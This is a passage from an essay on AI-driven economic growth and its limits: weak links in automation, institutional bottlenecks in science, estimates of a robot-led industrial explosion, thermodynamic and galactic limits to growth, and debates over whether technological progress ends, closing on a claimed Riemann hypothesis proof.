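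The blog Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because it expects robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person to arrive around 2030. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will spend at least several more decades doing jobs such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. If energy replaces people as the weak link, the same equation applies to energy, and σ still determines how much a shortage hurts, so the blog is not quite right that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. But a society can build power stations much faster than it can raise and train people.

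### When institutions set the pace

Some tasks stay slow even when machines can do them, because laws, professional rules or habits have not yet adapted. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit the transformation of society more than the speed of AI progress. They still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, and they founded a research organization, STABL, to study the obstacles between AI's abilities and its effects. An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

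Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Some people expect superintelligent AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Others reply that AI may speed up drug discovery but that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the second group has identified the right obstacle but ended its analysis too early. They want to know what prevents computer simulations from replacing some of the testing, and how regulators could work differently.

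Obstacles of this kind differ from the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's equations. A legal requirement for a human signature can survive any amount of technical progress, but a legislature can abolish it quickly. Institutions could therefore hold back some technologies for a century and others hardly at all, and countries that reform faster could pull ahead. This is a good reason to doubt that every field will speed up together, but a weaker reason to expect the whole world to change slowly, since one large country adopting a new technology might make it hard for others to refuse.

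Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. The solid but ordinary results of the Purdue swarms are consistent with this, since most were in mathematical fields where agents could check much of their own work. The contrast suggests that people will remain a weak link for longer where a good result is hard to recognize.

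### More papers without more understanding

AI could even make this weak link worse. *Could AI slow science?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) describes a "production-progress paradox": the number of scientific papers has been growing exponentially, but by several measures breakthroughs have not kept pace. Scientists advance their careers by publishing, so a tool that makes papers easier to write may increase their number without adding much understanding. The essay also notes that science, unlike a market, is good at rewarding truth but bad at absorbing technological shocks.

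More good work could lead to less progress if scientists cannot read it all. Suppose a field produces 1,000 papers a year, of which 100 are important, and its scientists have time to read 500 carefully. If they cannot tell in advance which ones matter, they find about 50 important papers. If AI then triples the total to 3,000 but raises the number of important papers only to 150, the scientists still read 500 and find only about 25 important ones.

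Some evidence suggests a conflict between what helps scientists and what helps science. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes research by James Evans and colleagues, who found that scientists who use AI write more papers, receive more citations and win promotion sooner, but that AI-assisted work concentrates on a smaller set of already popular questions. These are correlations, and ambitious scientists may be quicker both to adopt AI and to choose fashionable topics.

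The paradox has a less worrying explanation. If ideas get harder to find, each advance takes more research and probably more papers, even when every paper is as good as before. Kapoor and Narayanan would then be right that papers are a poor measure of progress but wrong to blame the way science works. Their argument is also mostly about AI used by people who compete to publish. Machines that could reliably judge one another's results would remove the shortage of readers, though if they shared the same blind spots, they might all miss the same important paper.

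### What the next few years could show

Economic growth is the most obvious test of the fast and slow futures. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870. If it is still growing at that rate in the early 2030s, the fast future in Version 0.4, with growth above 6 per cent by 2030, will be wrong. Growth of 5 or 6 per cent for several years would be very hard to reconcile with the slow future. Ordinary growth would be much weaker evidence about science itself, because GDP gives little weight to some of the most valuable discoveries. Conversable Economist points out that AI research might give people decades of extra healthy life, which could matter more than its effect on output.

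The rate at which machines take over new tasks should change before growth does. If machines take over 4 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, as they have in the computer industry, instead of 1.7 per cent, Jones and Tonetti's model points towards the fast future. Robots that could rewire an old house without help by about 2030 would support Bayesian Investor's view. A lasting rise in the share of income that goes to computing would also suggest that cheap computing was replacing other things, although a few years of high prices for scarce chips could produce the same rise.

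Kapoor and colleagues think the best test is what happens to inventions that already work. If promising drugs pile up awaiting trials and hospitals leave proven systems unused, institutions are what limits progress. If regulators shorten the wait within a few years of AI producing better drugs, institutions are less of an obstacle than they seemed. Kapoor and colleagues also plan to repeat their tests of open-ended research with newer models, and it would weaken their case if expert reviewers accepted the resulting papers.

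To find out whether AI is slowing science, which paper counts cannot show, researchers could compare fields that adopted AI early with similar fields that adopted it late, and see which produced more findings that other laboratories could repeat and build on. If the early adopters published three times as much but produced no more such findings, Kapoor and Narayanan would have a strong case.

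## Machines that build machines and the growth of industry

Industry could grow quickly even if science progressed slowly, because knowledge and physical production can each grow without the other. A country that built a thousand copies of a factory it already had would produce far more goods without learning anything new. Conversely, the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 added to the world's knowledge but not to its supply of steel or housing.

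Knowledge is also easier to share. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* gives the example of the Python programming language, which any number of people can use at once, whereas people sharing a building each have less space as more move in. A discovery also has to be made only once, while builders have to repeat their work for every new house.

An industrial explosion is rapid, sustained growth of physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. Until now, machines have needed people to run them. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calls this the critical brake on production, since nobody can manufacture new workers. If a town has 1,000 machinists and each already has a lathe, another 1,000 lathes would stand idle. It therefore makes more sense to consume most of what the economy produces than to invest it in more machines, and people do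 consume about four-fifths of it. Most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could produce the workers too, their owners could put most of the output into more factories and workers, which would then produce still more of both.

### A machine that copies itself

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to seriously study whether a machine could reproduce. One old objection was that a machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

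Von Neumann imagined a machine in a sea of spare parts, with a tape of instructions. The machine picks up a part, checks whether it is the one the tape calls for, and throws it back if not. When it has assembled a second machine, it copies the tape onto the new machine's blank tape and switches it on. The tape doesn't need to describe itself, because the machine first follows it and then copies it. Von Neumann later worked out the logic rigorously for patterns on a grid whose squares can each be in any of 29 states.

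The sea of parts leaves out the making of parts, which is most of what industry does. In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team tried to fill this gap with a design for a factory on the Moon. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published the design in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. A spacecraft would deliver a 100-ton "seed" whose robots would pave a platform 120 metres across, dig up lunar soil, extract metals and other materials, make parts and assemble them into new machines under a roof of solar cells.

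The team assumed that the seed could make 100 tons of its own components in one working year. That took two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the long lunar night. After 36 calendar years, ordinary doubling would give about 131,000 factories producing 13 million tons a year. The team also projected an output of about 3.7 billion tons by then, roughly that of all human industry at the time. But the higher figure requires all the factories to work together on each new one, so that a thousand of them could build the next in a thousandth of the time. That is hardly plausible, since some steps have to wait for others.

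The central problem was "closure", or whether the factory could make everything it was made of. About 90 per cent closure required 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of machinery. Full closure required 45 kilograms for a design that used only 18 chemical elements, and nearly 3,000 for one that used the same mix of elements as American industry. The team suggested that it might be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10 per cent as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics and ball bearings. If 5 per cent were imported, a thousand factories would need about 5,000 tons of parts from Earth, and the rate of delivery would limit how fast the factories could multiply.

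### How fast industry could double

Industry on Earth as a whole already makes all its own parts, so economists can estimate its doubling time from existing data. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a Forethought research note they describe as rough, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect growth to begin before robots replace people. AI would first direct human workers, for example by watching through their phones and advising them as they work. They guess that this could raise output about tenfold. Autonomous robot factories would come next, and eventually atomic-scale machines, because small things are quicker to build.

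Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly robot factories could duplicate themselves by comparing what manufacturers produce with what their buildings and equipment are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had made only new factories, they could have duplicated their own in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that working day and night under AI management would cut this to a year or less.

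They also estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. If a manual worker earns $40,000 a year, a robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive does $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price includes little of the factory's cost, and a robot population that kept doubling would need new factories. Including their cost raises the estimate to one to two years, or about half that if AI replaces the engineers. The main text gives a doubling time of about a year, while the appendix gives "a few years", so the estimate is uncertain by a factor of two or three.

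Manufacturers also depend on mines, power stations and builders. Binder includes these in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to calculate how fast all the industries together could grow with present methods and no human labour. For example, if $100 of equipment makes $70 of new equipment in a year, after supplying its own materials, and $10 of the old equipment wears out, the total grows by 60 per cent.

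The table shows his results for factories that run around the clock, as in wartime, and how long a thousandfold increase would take at each rate.

| What the estimate includes | Doubling time | Thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 years | 8 years |
| Also the cost of robots and chips | 0.9 years | 9 years |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 1 year | 10 years |
| Also construction and delivery delays | 1.2 years | 12 years |
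| Also goods for people to consume | 2.2 years | 22 years |

These rates apply to an economy that consists mostly of heavy industry. Binder expects the change from today's economy to take several years, and the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four.

In September 2026, the Chinese company UBTECH opened a factory that aims to make more than 10,000 humanoid robots a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). Suppose robots took over all the work there and at its suppliers, and output doubled every two years. After 20 years, output would be about 10 million robots a year, because ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. The same growth would take 10 years if output doubled every year, and 60 years if it doubled every six years, which is how long the world's stock of robots most recently took to double.

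Growth could also speed up as manufacturers gained experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the number of robots. If it doubles after every three, and the first three doublings of robots take a year each, the thousandfold increase takes less than five and a half years instead of ten. Factories and other equipment might improve more slowly than robots, though, and would then limit how fast production could grow.

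Davidson and Hadshar use animals with brains to set an upper limit on the speed of growth. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. The limit is loose because industry has to start with ore, while animals eat food that other organisms have already made, much as von Neumann's machine uses ready-made parts.

One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, part of Binder's series, thought that advanced chip production might hold back the whole expansion, perhaps after the fourth doubling. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the total and that companies could compensate for slow construction by starting more factories, but he conceded that his tables might hide such a bottleneck inside a larger sector.

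Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output, or a little over three doublings. Growth far beyond that would need some other purpose, such as an arms race.

The person who posted Forethought's interview with Binder on the EA Forum thought that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. This seems right, because the calculation assumes full automation, and Binder accepts that economists who expect slow growth may be correct if full automation never happens.

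### What robots could do by late 2026

Robots were still far from running an economy. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that humanoid robots from the company Figure completed 56 per cent of trials in tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. This was rapid progress, as a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed only 9 per cent. But a robot with a 56 per cent success rate would complete five such tasks in a row only about one time in eighteen.

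Factories are more predictable than homes, but robots still have difficulty with soft materials there too. The People's Daily Online article *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots that have to separate two pieces of fabric in Chinese garment factories. They distort the cloth if they grip too hard and cannot pick it up if they grip too gently.

Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, but most of the recent growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues rather than manufacturing. Industrial plans were cautious. The logistics company GXO intended to put up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials went well, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik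 plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

Binder argues that the machines' bodies are already good enough and that they lack only a competent controller. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to perform surgery. An AI that could do every remote job could operate such machines too. This is a good argument about hardware, but Binder says current AI is not close to doing every remote job.

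Binder adds that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. If production doubled every year, that would take a little over four years. Growth would then slow sharply unless machines had learned to do the remaining tasks. It would slow sooner if many of the freed workers could not do them.

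### Materials, energy and permission

Mineral supplies would probably slow growth only slightly, because mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per ton over the first several doublings, as the best deposits ran out. Together with smaller increases for other ores, this lowers the growth rate only from about 0.79 a year to 0.77. Rare materials could constrain growth more. One reader calculated that getting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy, though manufacturers would use less of these metals as prices rose.

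Energy matters more, because building enough equipment for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. With nuclear power, or with solar panels and batteries, Binder's estimate of the doubling time rises from about 0.9 years to between 1.4 and 1.5 years. His solar estimate includes only four hours of storage, which he agrees is not enough, so the true solar figure would be higher.

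Greater efficiency would help only to a limited extent. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that the chemistry of extraction sets a minimum energy requirement for most materials, ranging from a few megajoules per kilogram to a few tens. Large industrial processes are already fairly close to these minimums. Making a thousand times as much steel would therefore take hundreds of times as much energy, even with excellent engineering.

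Governments could also restrict an industrial explosion, but Binder thinks regulation would slow it and probably not stop it, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and the country that allowed it would soon be much richer. Suppose two countries start with equal output. One reinvests everything and grows at a rate of 0.8 a year, while the other reinvests half and grows half as fast. After two years the first produces about twice as much. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in industrial growth, so that a country could win the industrial race even if it lost the race to build advanced AI.

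This is a better argument against a permanent ban than against a long delay. A country needs machine tools, chips and power stations before it can start doubling, and few countries have them all. If those few agreed to go slowly, the others could not overtake them in a year or two.

### Waste heat

*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) criticizes the belief that growing knowledge is an unlimited source of prosperity. This criticism does not apply to Binder's calculation, which needs no new knowledge. Heat is a more serious problem, because almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space.

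Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion from the Sun. If energy use grew a thousandfold and nuclear power supplied the increase, the planet would have to radiate about a sixth more heat. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the temperature would rise by about 4 per cent on the absolute scale, or roughly 10 °C, before counting effects such as melting ice. A hundredfold increase would add about 1 °C.

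Solar power adds less heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway, but the supply is limited. Davidson and Hadshar consider an industry that uses 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the planet, which is about 500 times humanity's present energy use. Reaching that level would take about nine doublings, or 9 to 18 years if energy use grew in step with output and doubled every one to two years. Limits on waste heat and sunlight would therefore do little to prevent an industrial explosion, but they would end one on Earth fairly soon.

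### From Mercury to other galaxies

Industry could keep growing for much longer in space. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how a civilization might send self-copying machines to every galaxy it could reach. They wanted to show that the absence of visible aliens is even more puzzling than people had thought, since aliens in millions of other galaxies could have reached ours by now.

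Armstrong and Sandberg's plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet, launch the material into space and turn it into more solar collectors, which beam energy back for further mining. They assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful energy, a tenth of that energy lifts material off the planet, half the material is usable, and each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit. On these assumptions, the machines would take 31 years to dismantle Mercury and surround the Sun with collectors.

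On these figures, one square kilometre of collectors provides enough energy to make about 670 more in five years. That is a doubling time of roughly six months, not counting the time needed to build the mining machines and factories. Surrounding the Sun takes about 55 doublings, so even if each doubling took two years, the job would take only 110 years.

The collectors then power the launch of small probes, each with a rocket to slow it on arrival. The last two columns of the table show how long the collectors would have to run to launch them all, depending on the mass of the self-copying machine each probe carries.

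| Rocket | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | 30-gram machine | 500-ton machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the title is therefore only the time needed to collect energy for the fusion launch. The longest journeys would take billions of years.

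The result depends on two broad assumptions. The first is that people can eventually do anything that happens in nature, and the second is that they can automate any task they can perform. The 30-gram machine follows from the first assumption, since an acorn can weigh as little as a gram and still grow into a tree that makes more acorns. The 500-ton machine comes from a deliberately cautious 1980 design. Either machine would have to restart after an immensely long journey, find raw materials and build an industry without help.

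Armstrong and Sandberg consider the rockets and the dust between galaxies the weakest points of their proposal. Stopping a 30-gram machine travelling at 80 per cent of light speed takes a fusion rocket of nearly 14 tons, and a slightly less efficient engine would need far more fuel. With ten times as much coarse dust as they assume, probes would have trouble getting beyond the small group of galaxies around our own.

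## Whether technological progress comes to an end

Armstrong and Sandberg's first assumption, that people can eventually do anything that happens in nature, is a claim about where technology ends up. A civilization is technologically mature when it has nearly all the capabilities that physics and its resources allow. It could still compose music, settle new planets and make its spacecraft more comfortable, but its engineers would no longer find a fundamentally better engine, because none would be possible.

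### The completion conjecture

The best-known reason to think that civilization is heading for this state is Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", a civilization will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that any possible technology could provide. A technology is possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

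Limiting the claim to "important basic" capabilities makes it easier to defend. The encyclopedia entry *Technological completion conjecture* omits this limit and covers every capability that physics allows. That version would be false if even one physically possible machine were never built because nobody had a use for it.

Bostrom compares research effort to sand poured into a box. Where people pour the sand determines which corners fill first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. A government that refuses to fund research on ageing may delay a treatment by decades, but general advances in biology could later make the treatment easy enough for a small company to develop.

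He says the conjecture could fail if a capability is possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort, or if it is within reach but nobody ever pursues it, even while other research continues.

The conjecture depends heavily on the word "effectively". Suppose research effort halves every century. Research would never stop, but all of it together would amount to only about 144 years of work at today's level. In Jones's equation, technology would then level off. If effort stayed constant, technology would keep rising without limit, however steep the diminishing returns, though ever more slowly. The conjecture therefore assumes a civilization that keeps up its research for as long as the hardest capability takes to develop, perhaps millions of years, and it gives no reason to expect one. Autonomous research would help in one respect, since machines could carry on after people had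 lost interest.

### Finished, too expensive or stopped

Progress could end because nothing important is left to invent. Computer chips show how this might happen in one field. An ordinary computer must release a minimum amount of energy, called Landauer's limit, whenever it erases a bit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule and could perform at most about 3 × 10^19, or three million times as many. If efficiency doubled every two years, chips would reach the limit in about 43 years. Further research could not make them more efficient, although reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might get around the limit.

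Progress could also end with a lot left to invent, if further advances take more resources than they return. Bostrom describes Joseph Tainter's account of how this happened to past societies. They secured food and energy by adding officials, infrastructure, armies and colonies, until the extra complexity was no longer worth the resources it required. Similarly, if physicists could find the next particle only with an accelerator that used a tenth of the world's output for a century, people might reasonably never look for it.

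Bostrom replies that difficulty usually only delays a technology. If a hard problem divides into feasible steps, a civilization with enough time can complete them all. A permanent obstacle would have to be something like an enormous system that fails if any part is wrong and whose parts can't be tested separately. It would also have to block every route to radically greater capabilities, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. This is a good reply to the claim that some technologies are too hard, but a weaker one to the claim that they are too expensive, because a civilization could afford every step and still prefer to spend the money on something else.

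Finally, a society might choose to stop research or be forced to. A ban would have to bind every country and every secret laboratory for tens of thousands of years. Enforcing it might take surveillance or mind control so powerful that human life would change fundamentally anyway. Bostrom therefore thinks a voluntary halt is unlikely, though he allows that a very stable political system with such powers might preserve itself.

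A catastrophe could end technological progress without any agreement to stop. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers the possibility that there is some level of technology at which civilization almost certainly gets devastated. His examples include tools that would let almost anyone with basic training in biology kill millions of people. A civilization that discovered such tools before it had any defence against them might lose the ability to do research.

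### More economies than atoms

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, argues that growth at the present rate must end within 10,000 years, whatever the reason. His calculation has four steps:

1. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles about every 35 years.
2. After 8,200 years, it is 1.02^8,200 times its original size, or about 3 × 10^70.
3. By a high estimate, the galaxy has 4.5 × 10^12 times the mass of the Sun, which is about 2 × 10^30 kilograms. Dividing the total by the mass of a hydrogen atom, 1.67 × 10^−27 kilograms, gives about 5.4 × 10^69 atoms. The true number is lower, since all other atoms are heavier.
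4. Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's.

Nobody could bring in more atoms from outside the galaxy in time, because even light would take far longer than 8,200 years to get there. Light could not cross most of the galaxy in that time either, so the calculation includes more atoms than anyone could reach. But at 2 per cent a year, an economy grows tenfold every 116 years, so even a count a million times too high would change the date by only about 700 years.

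The growth rate matters much more. This table shows how long an economy could grow before it reached one present-day world economy per atom, assuming 10^70 atoms.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Time to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 8,100 years |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 1,700 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 610 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 230 years |
| About 4,100 times larger each year | 1 month | 19 years |

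Karnofsky expects people to run out of new insights and resources well before continued growth would require several economies the size of today's for each atom in the galaxy. He concludes that growth will slow down, speed up until it meets a limit, or end in collapse. His calculation shows that the steady growth of recent generations is temporary, but not which of these outcomes will follow.

### Whether value and knowledge have the same limit

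An obvious objection is that people could become richer without using more material, for example by making more beautiful music. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* argues that an economy with a constant energy supply must eventually stop growing, because efficiency cannot improve forever. That is persuasive for steel and transport, but music can improve without taking more energy to play.

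Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, answers the objection with a deliberately extreme example. He imagines one person for every atom in the galaxy, each having a year so happy that every second of it is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds (Karnofsky uses ten times too many), so this would be worth about 3 × 10^77 times the present world economy. At 2 per cent growth a year, the economy would reach that size in about 9,000 years, less than 900 years after it reached one present world economy per atom.

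Karnofsky admits that this does not prove such growth impossible, since some future experience might be even more valuable. But the only reason to expect 2 per cent growth to last that long is a trend that is a couple of centuries old.

The argument is much weaker against progress that doesn't continue at a constant percentage rate. If the economy grew each year by the same absolute amount as now, it would be only about 165 times its present size after 8,200 years. Its growth rate would approach zero, but it would keep growing until it ran short of materials.

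Learning could continue for longer. If each of the galaxy's 10^70 atoms stored one bit, the galaxy could hold only 10^70 bits at a time. But those bits could be arranged in 2^(10^70) ways, too many for any civilization to work through. A civilization could therefore keep learning indefinitely, provided it forgot some things to make room for others. Most of the arrangements would be meaningless, though, and we cannot infer from their number how many are worth knowing.

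### Explanations without end

The physicist David Deutsch thinks the supply of things worth knowing is unlimited. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that the search for good explanations of why the world is as it is need never end. Deutsch also rejects the idea of a final theory of physics in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, an interview by Horgan, who had written *The End of Science*. Deutsch guesses that deeper theories "will always reveal still deeper problems".

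The history of physics gives Deutsch some support. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses but could not explain why. Isaac Newton explained it with a law of gravity, but could not explain how gravity could act instantly across empty space. Albert Einstein solved that problem, but physicists still do not know how to unite his theory with quantum mechanics. This history gives good reason to think physics is unfinished, but only weak support for the claim that it can never be finished, especially for Deutsch, who follows the philosopher Karl Popper in denying that past patterns justify predictions.

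In Naval's *David Deutsch* (2023), Deutsch concedes that nobody can rule out a limit to progress. A "brick wall" could exist somewhere in the universe of ideas, just as an unseen planet could be about to hit the Earth. He objects only to basing an argument on such a wall when nobody can explain why it should be there. This is a fair objection to vague predictions that science will run out. But his own expectation of endless problems also needs an explanation, and some limits on technology, such as the speed of light, already have one.

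Deutsch accepts limits of that kind. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes his claim, which he calls a "momentous dichotomy," that anything the laws of physics do not forbid is achievable with the right knowledge. This sounds much like the completion conjecture, but Bostrom also pictures the possible capabilities as a box of finite volume. If there were infinitely many important capabilities and a civilization obtained one every year, it would eventually obtain each of them, so the conjecture would be true. But it would never have nearly all of them, so it would never reach maturity.

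Bostrom and Deutsch could also both be right, because new explanations do not always bring new capabilities. Physicists might keep finding deeper explanations of the electron's mass long after engineers have built the best possible electric motor.

### A galaxy of modest technology

*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (Corbet, 2025) suggests that the best possible technology may not be far beyond our own. Corbet starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have found no aliens, which Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to sharpen. He looks for the least exotic explanation, an approach he calls "radical mundanity".

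Corbet first assumes that technology has a limit, particularly in energy use. Under this assumption, other civilizations may be much more advanced than ours, but they have made no further leap comparable to harnessing electricity and do not exploit unknown laws of physics. He also assumes that the galaxy contains a modest number of civilizations near that limit. His figure of about 100,000 is just the middle of an enormous range.

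Such civilizations would not surround stars with solar collectors, either because they could not or because they would have no use for so much power. They might send out self-copying probes, but each new civilization they met would be much like the last, and they would still fear that the probes might become dangerous. If a civilization lost interest after 100 encounters, it would have explored about a thousandth of the galaxy. That would take roughly two million years if its probes spread at a thousandth of the speed of light.

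Corbet cites several signs that technology is already slowing. According to one study, papers and patents have become less disruptive. Computer chips are improving more slowly, and Americans have used less energy per person since 1979. He also sees no obvious use for answers to questions such as what dark matter is made of.

None of this is strong evidence of a ceiling. Diminishing returns would make discoveries rarer even without one. Lower energy use partly reflects better cars and appliances, and it shows what people want more than what they could do. The uses of electricity were not obvious to the first people who studied it, either. Corbet adds that any sudden acceleration caused by AI will affect the virtual world far more than the physical one. In 2026, mathematics moved much faster than laboratory science, which fits that prediction so far.

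The failure to detect alien civilizations is hard to interpret because opposite theories predict it. *SETI's blind spot* (2026) argues that civilizations advance so rapidly that others have almost no time to detect them, though it grants that large structures might outlast their builders. We would also detect nothing if we were alone. A detection would be far more informative, since Corbet says that finding a powerful beacon, a swarm of energy collectors around a star or an alien object in the Solar System would disprove his hypothesis.

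Corbet thinks the weakest point of his explanation may be that it requires every civilization to refrain from filling the galaxy with probes. This is a serious weakness, because if each of 100,000 civilizations independently had a 99.99 per cent chance of refraining, the chance that all of them did would be about one in 22,000. A physical barrier that stopped everyone would avoid the problem, but Corbet relies mainly on boredom and fear to explain the restraint.

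### Evidence for a higher ceiling

Physics seems to leave plenty of room for improvement in computing, at least. Besides the three-million-fold improvement in chips, Forethought estimates that better software could make AI training about 10^12 times as efficient. The estimate for chips is firmer because it comes from thermodynamics. The software estimate depends on a guess, made before GPT-6 existed, that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations, compared with 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning. If it took only 10^27, the remaining room for improvement would shrink a hundredfold. Corbet could accept large gains in computing and still deny that they lead to starships.

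Engineers can sometimes show that a starship or other machine is possible long before anyone builds it. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Arthur C. Clarke anticipated communications satellites by about 19 years. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose successful predictions, and points out that almost nobody has worked out how hard it would be for a large workforce of AIs to build molecular nanotechnology or a swarm of collectors around the Sun. Showing that a machine is possible therefore doesn't establish whether it would ever be worth its cost.

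Past growth is little help in locating a ceiling on technology. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, growth in hardware and software efficiency slows as each approaches its maximum. In a simple version of this idea, growth starts near 2 per cent and falls in proportion to the share of the maximum reached. It is still 1.98 per cent when technology is at 1 per cent of its maximum, and 1 per cent at the halfway point. The difference between 1.98 and 2 per cent is too small to detect in real data, so two centuries of steady growth are compatible with a ceiling at a hundred times the present level or with no ceiling.

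### Speed and destination

How far technology can advance and how soon a civilization reaches that limit are separate questions, and people who seem to disagree about one may disagree about the other. *The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky's collection of essays from Cold Takes, describes a "conservative" view in which progress stagnates and civilizations repeatedly fall, so people can't settle the galaxy until 100,000 years from now. On a chart of the galaxy's whole history, the gap between this century and that date is less than a pixel wide.

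Weak links, slow clinical trials and low returns to AI research are good reasons to expect it to be delayed, but a reason to think it will never happen has to hold for 100,000 years and longer. That reason could be a physical obstacle to living on other planets, for example, or a catastrophe that leaves no intelligent life or machines behind. The speed of development could affect the chance of such a catastrophe, so the questions of whether and when are not completely independent.

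Two futures can also differ even if they reach the same capabilities. Suppose two civilizations both learn to stop ageing and to build almost anything from common rock. In one, a single company's machines invent everything within 20 years, and the owners decide who may use it. In the other, thousands of laboratories in a hundred countries take 2,000 years, and the results spread as they appear. Bostrom also points out that having a capability does not mean using it in a particular way, or at all.

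The slower civilization might also have more chances to reconsider its decisions. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this century could bring lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or the division of resources become very hard to change for a very long time. If that happened in the faster civilization, then by the time the slower one finished its last invention, the company's heirs might still be deciding who was allowed to grow old.

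## Scientific results that people cannot follow

If machines invented everything within 20 years, people would have very little time to learn how any of it worked. They might still trust and use the inventions. People can trust, understand or use a result without doing either of the other two.

### Trust, understanding and use

In 2016, three computer scientists divided the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. They also proved that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. The computer-generated proof took up 200 terabytes. Other programs can check it, but it doesn't explain what is special about 7,825, and the result has no obvious use.

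Understanding a result means knowing why it holds. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Percy Heawood found a mistake in the proof in 1890, but Kempe's main idea was still good, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken built on it when they proved the theorem with a computer in 1976. In the 86 years between Heawood's discovery and the computer proof, mathematicians understood much of why four colours are enough but had no sound proof that they were.

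People can also use something they neither trust nor understand. A doctor can give a dying patient an experimental drug before anyone knows whether or how it works.

### A proof without a paper

In November 2026, mathematicians got an excellent reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis but almost no understanding of why it is true. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

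If the Riemann hypothesis is true, it gives mathematicians the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from the standard estimate. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. Under the hypothesis, the error for any number *x* of a million or more is less than √*x* × ln *x*/(8π), which is about 550 when *x* is a million.

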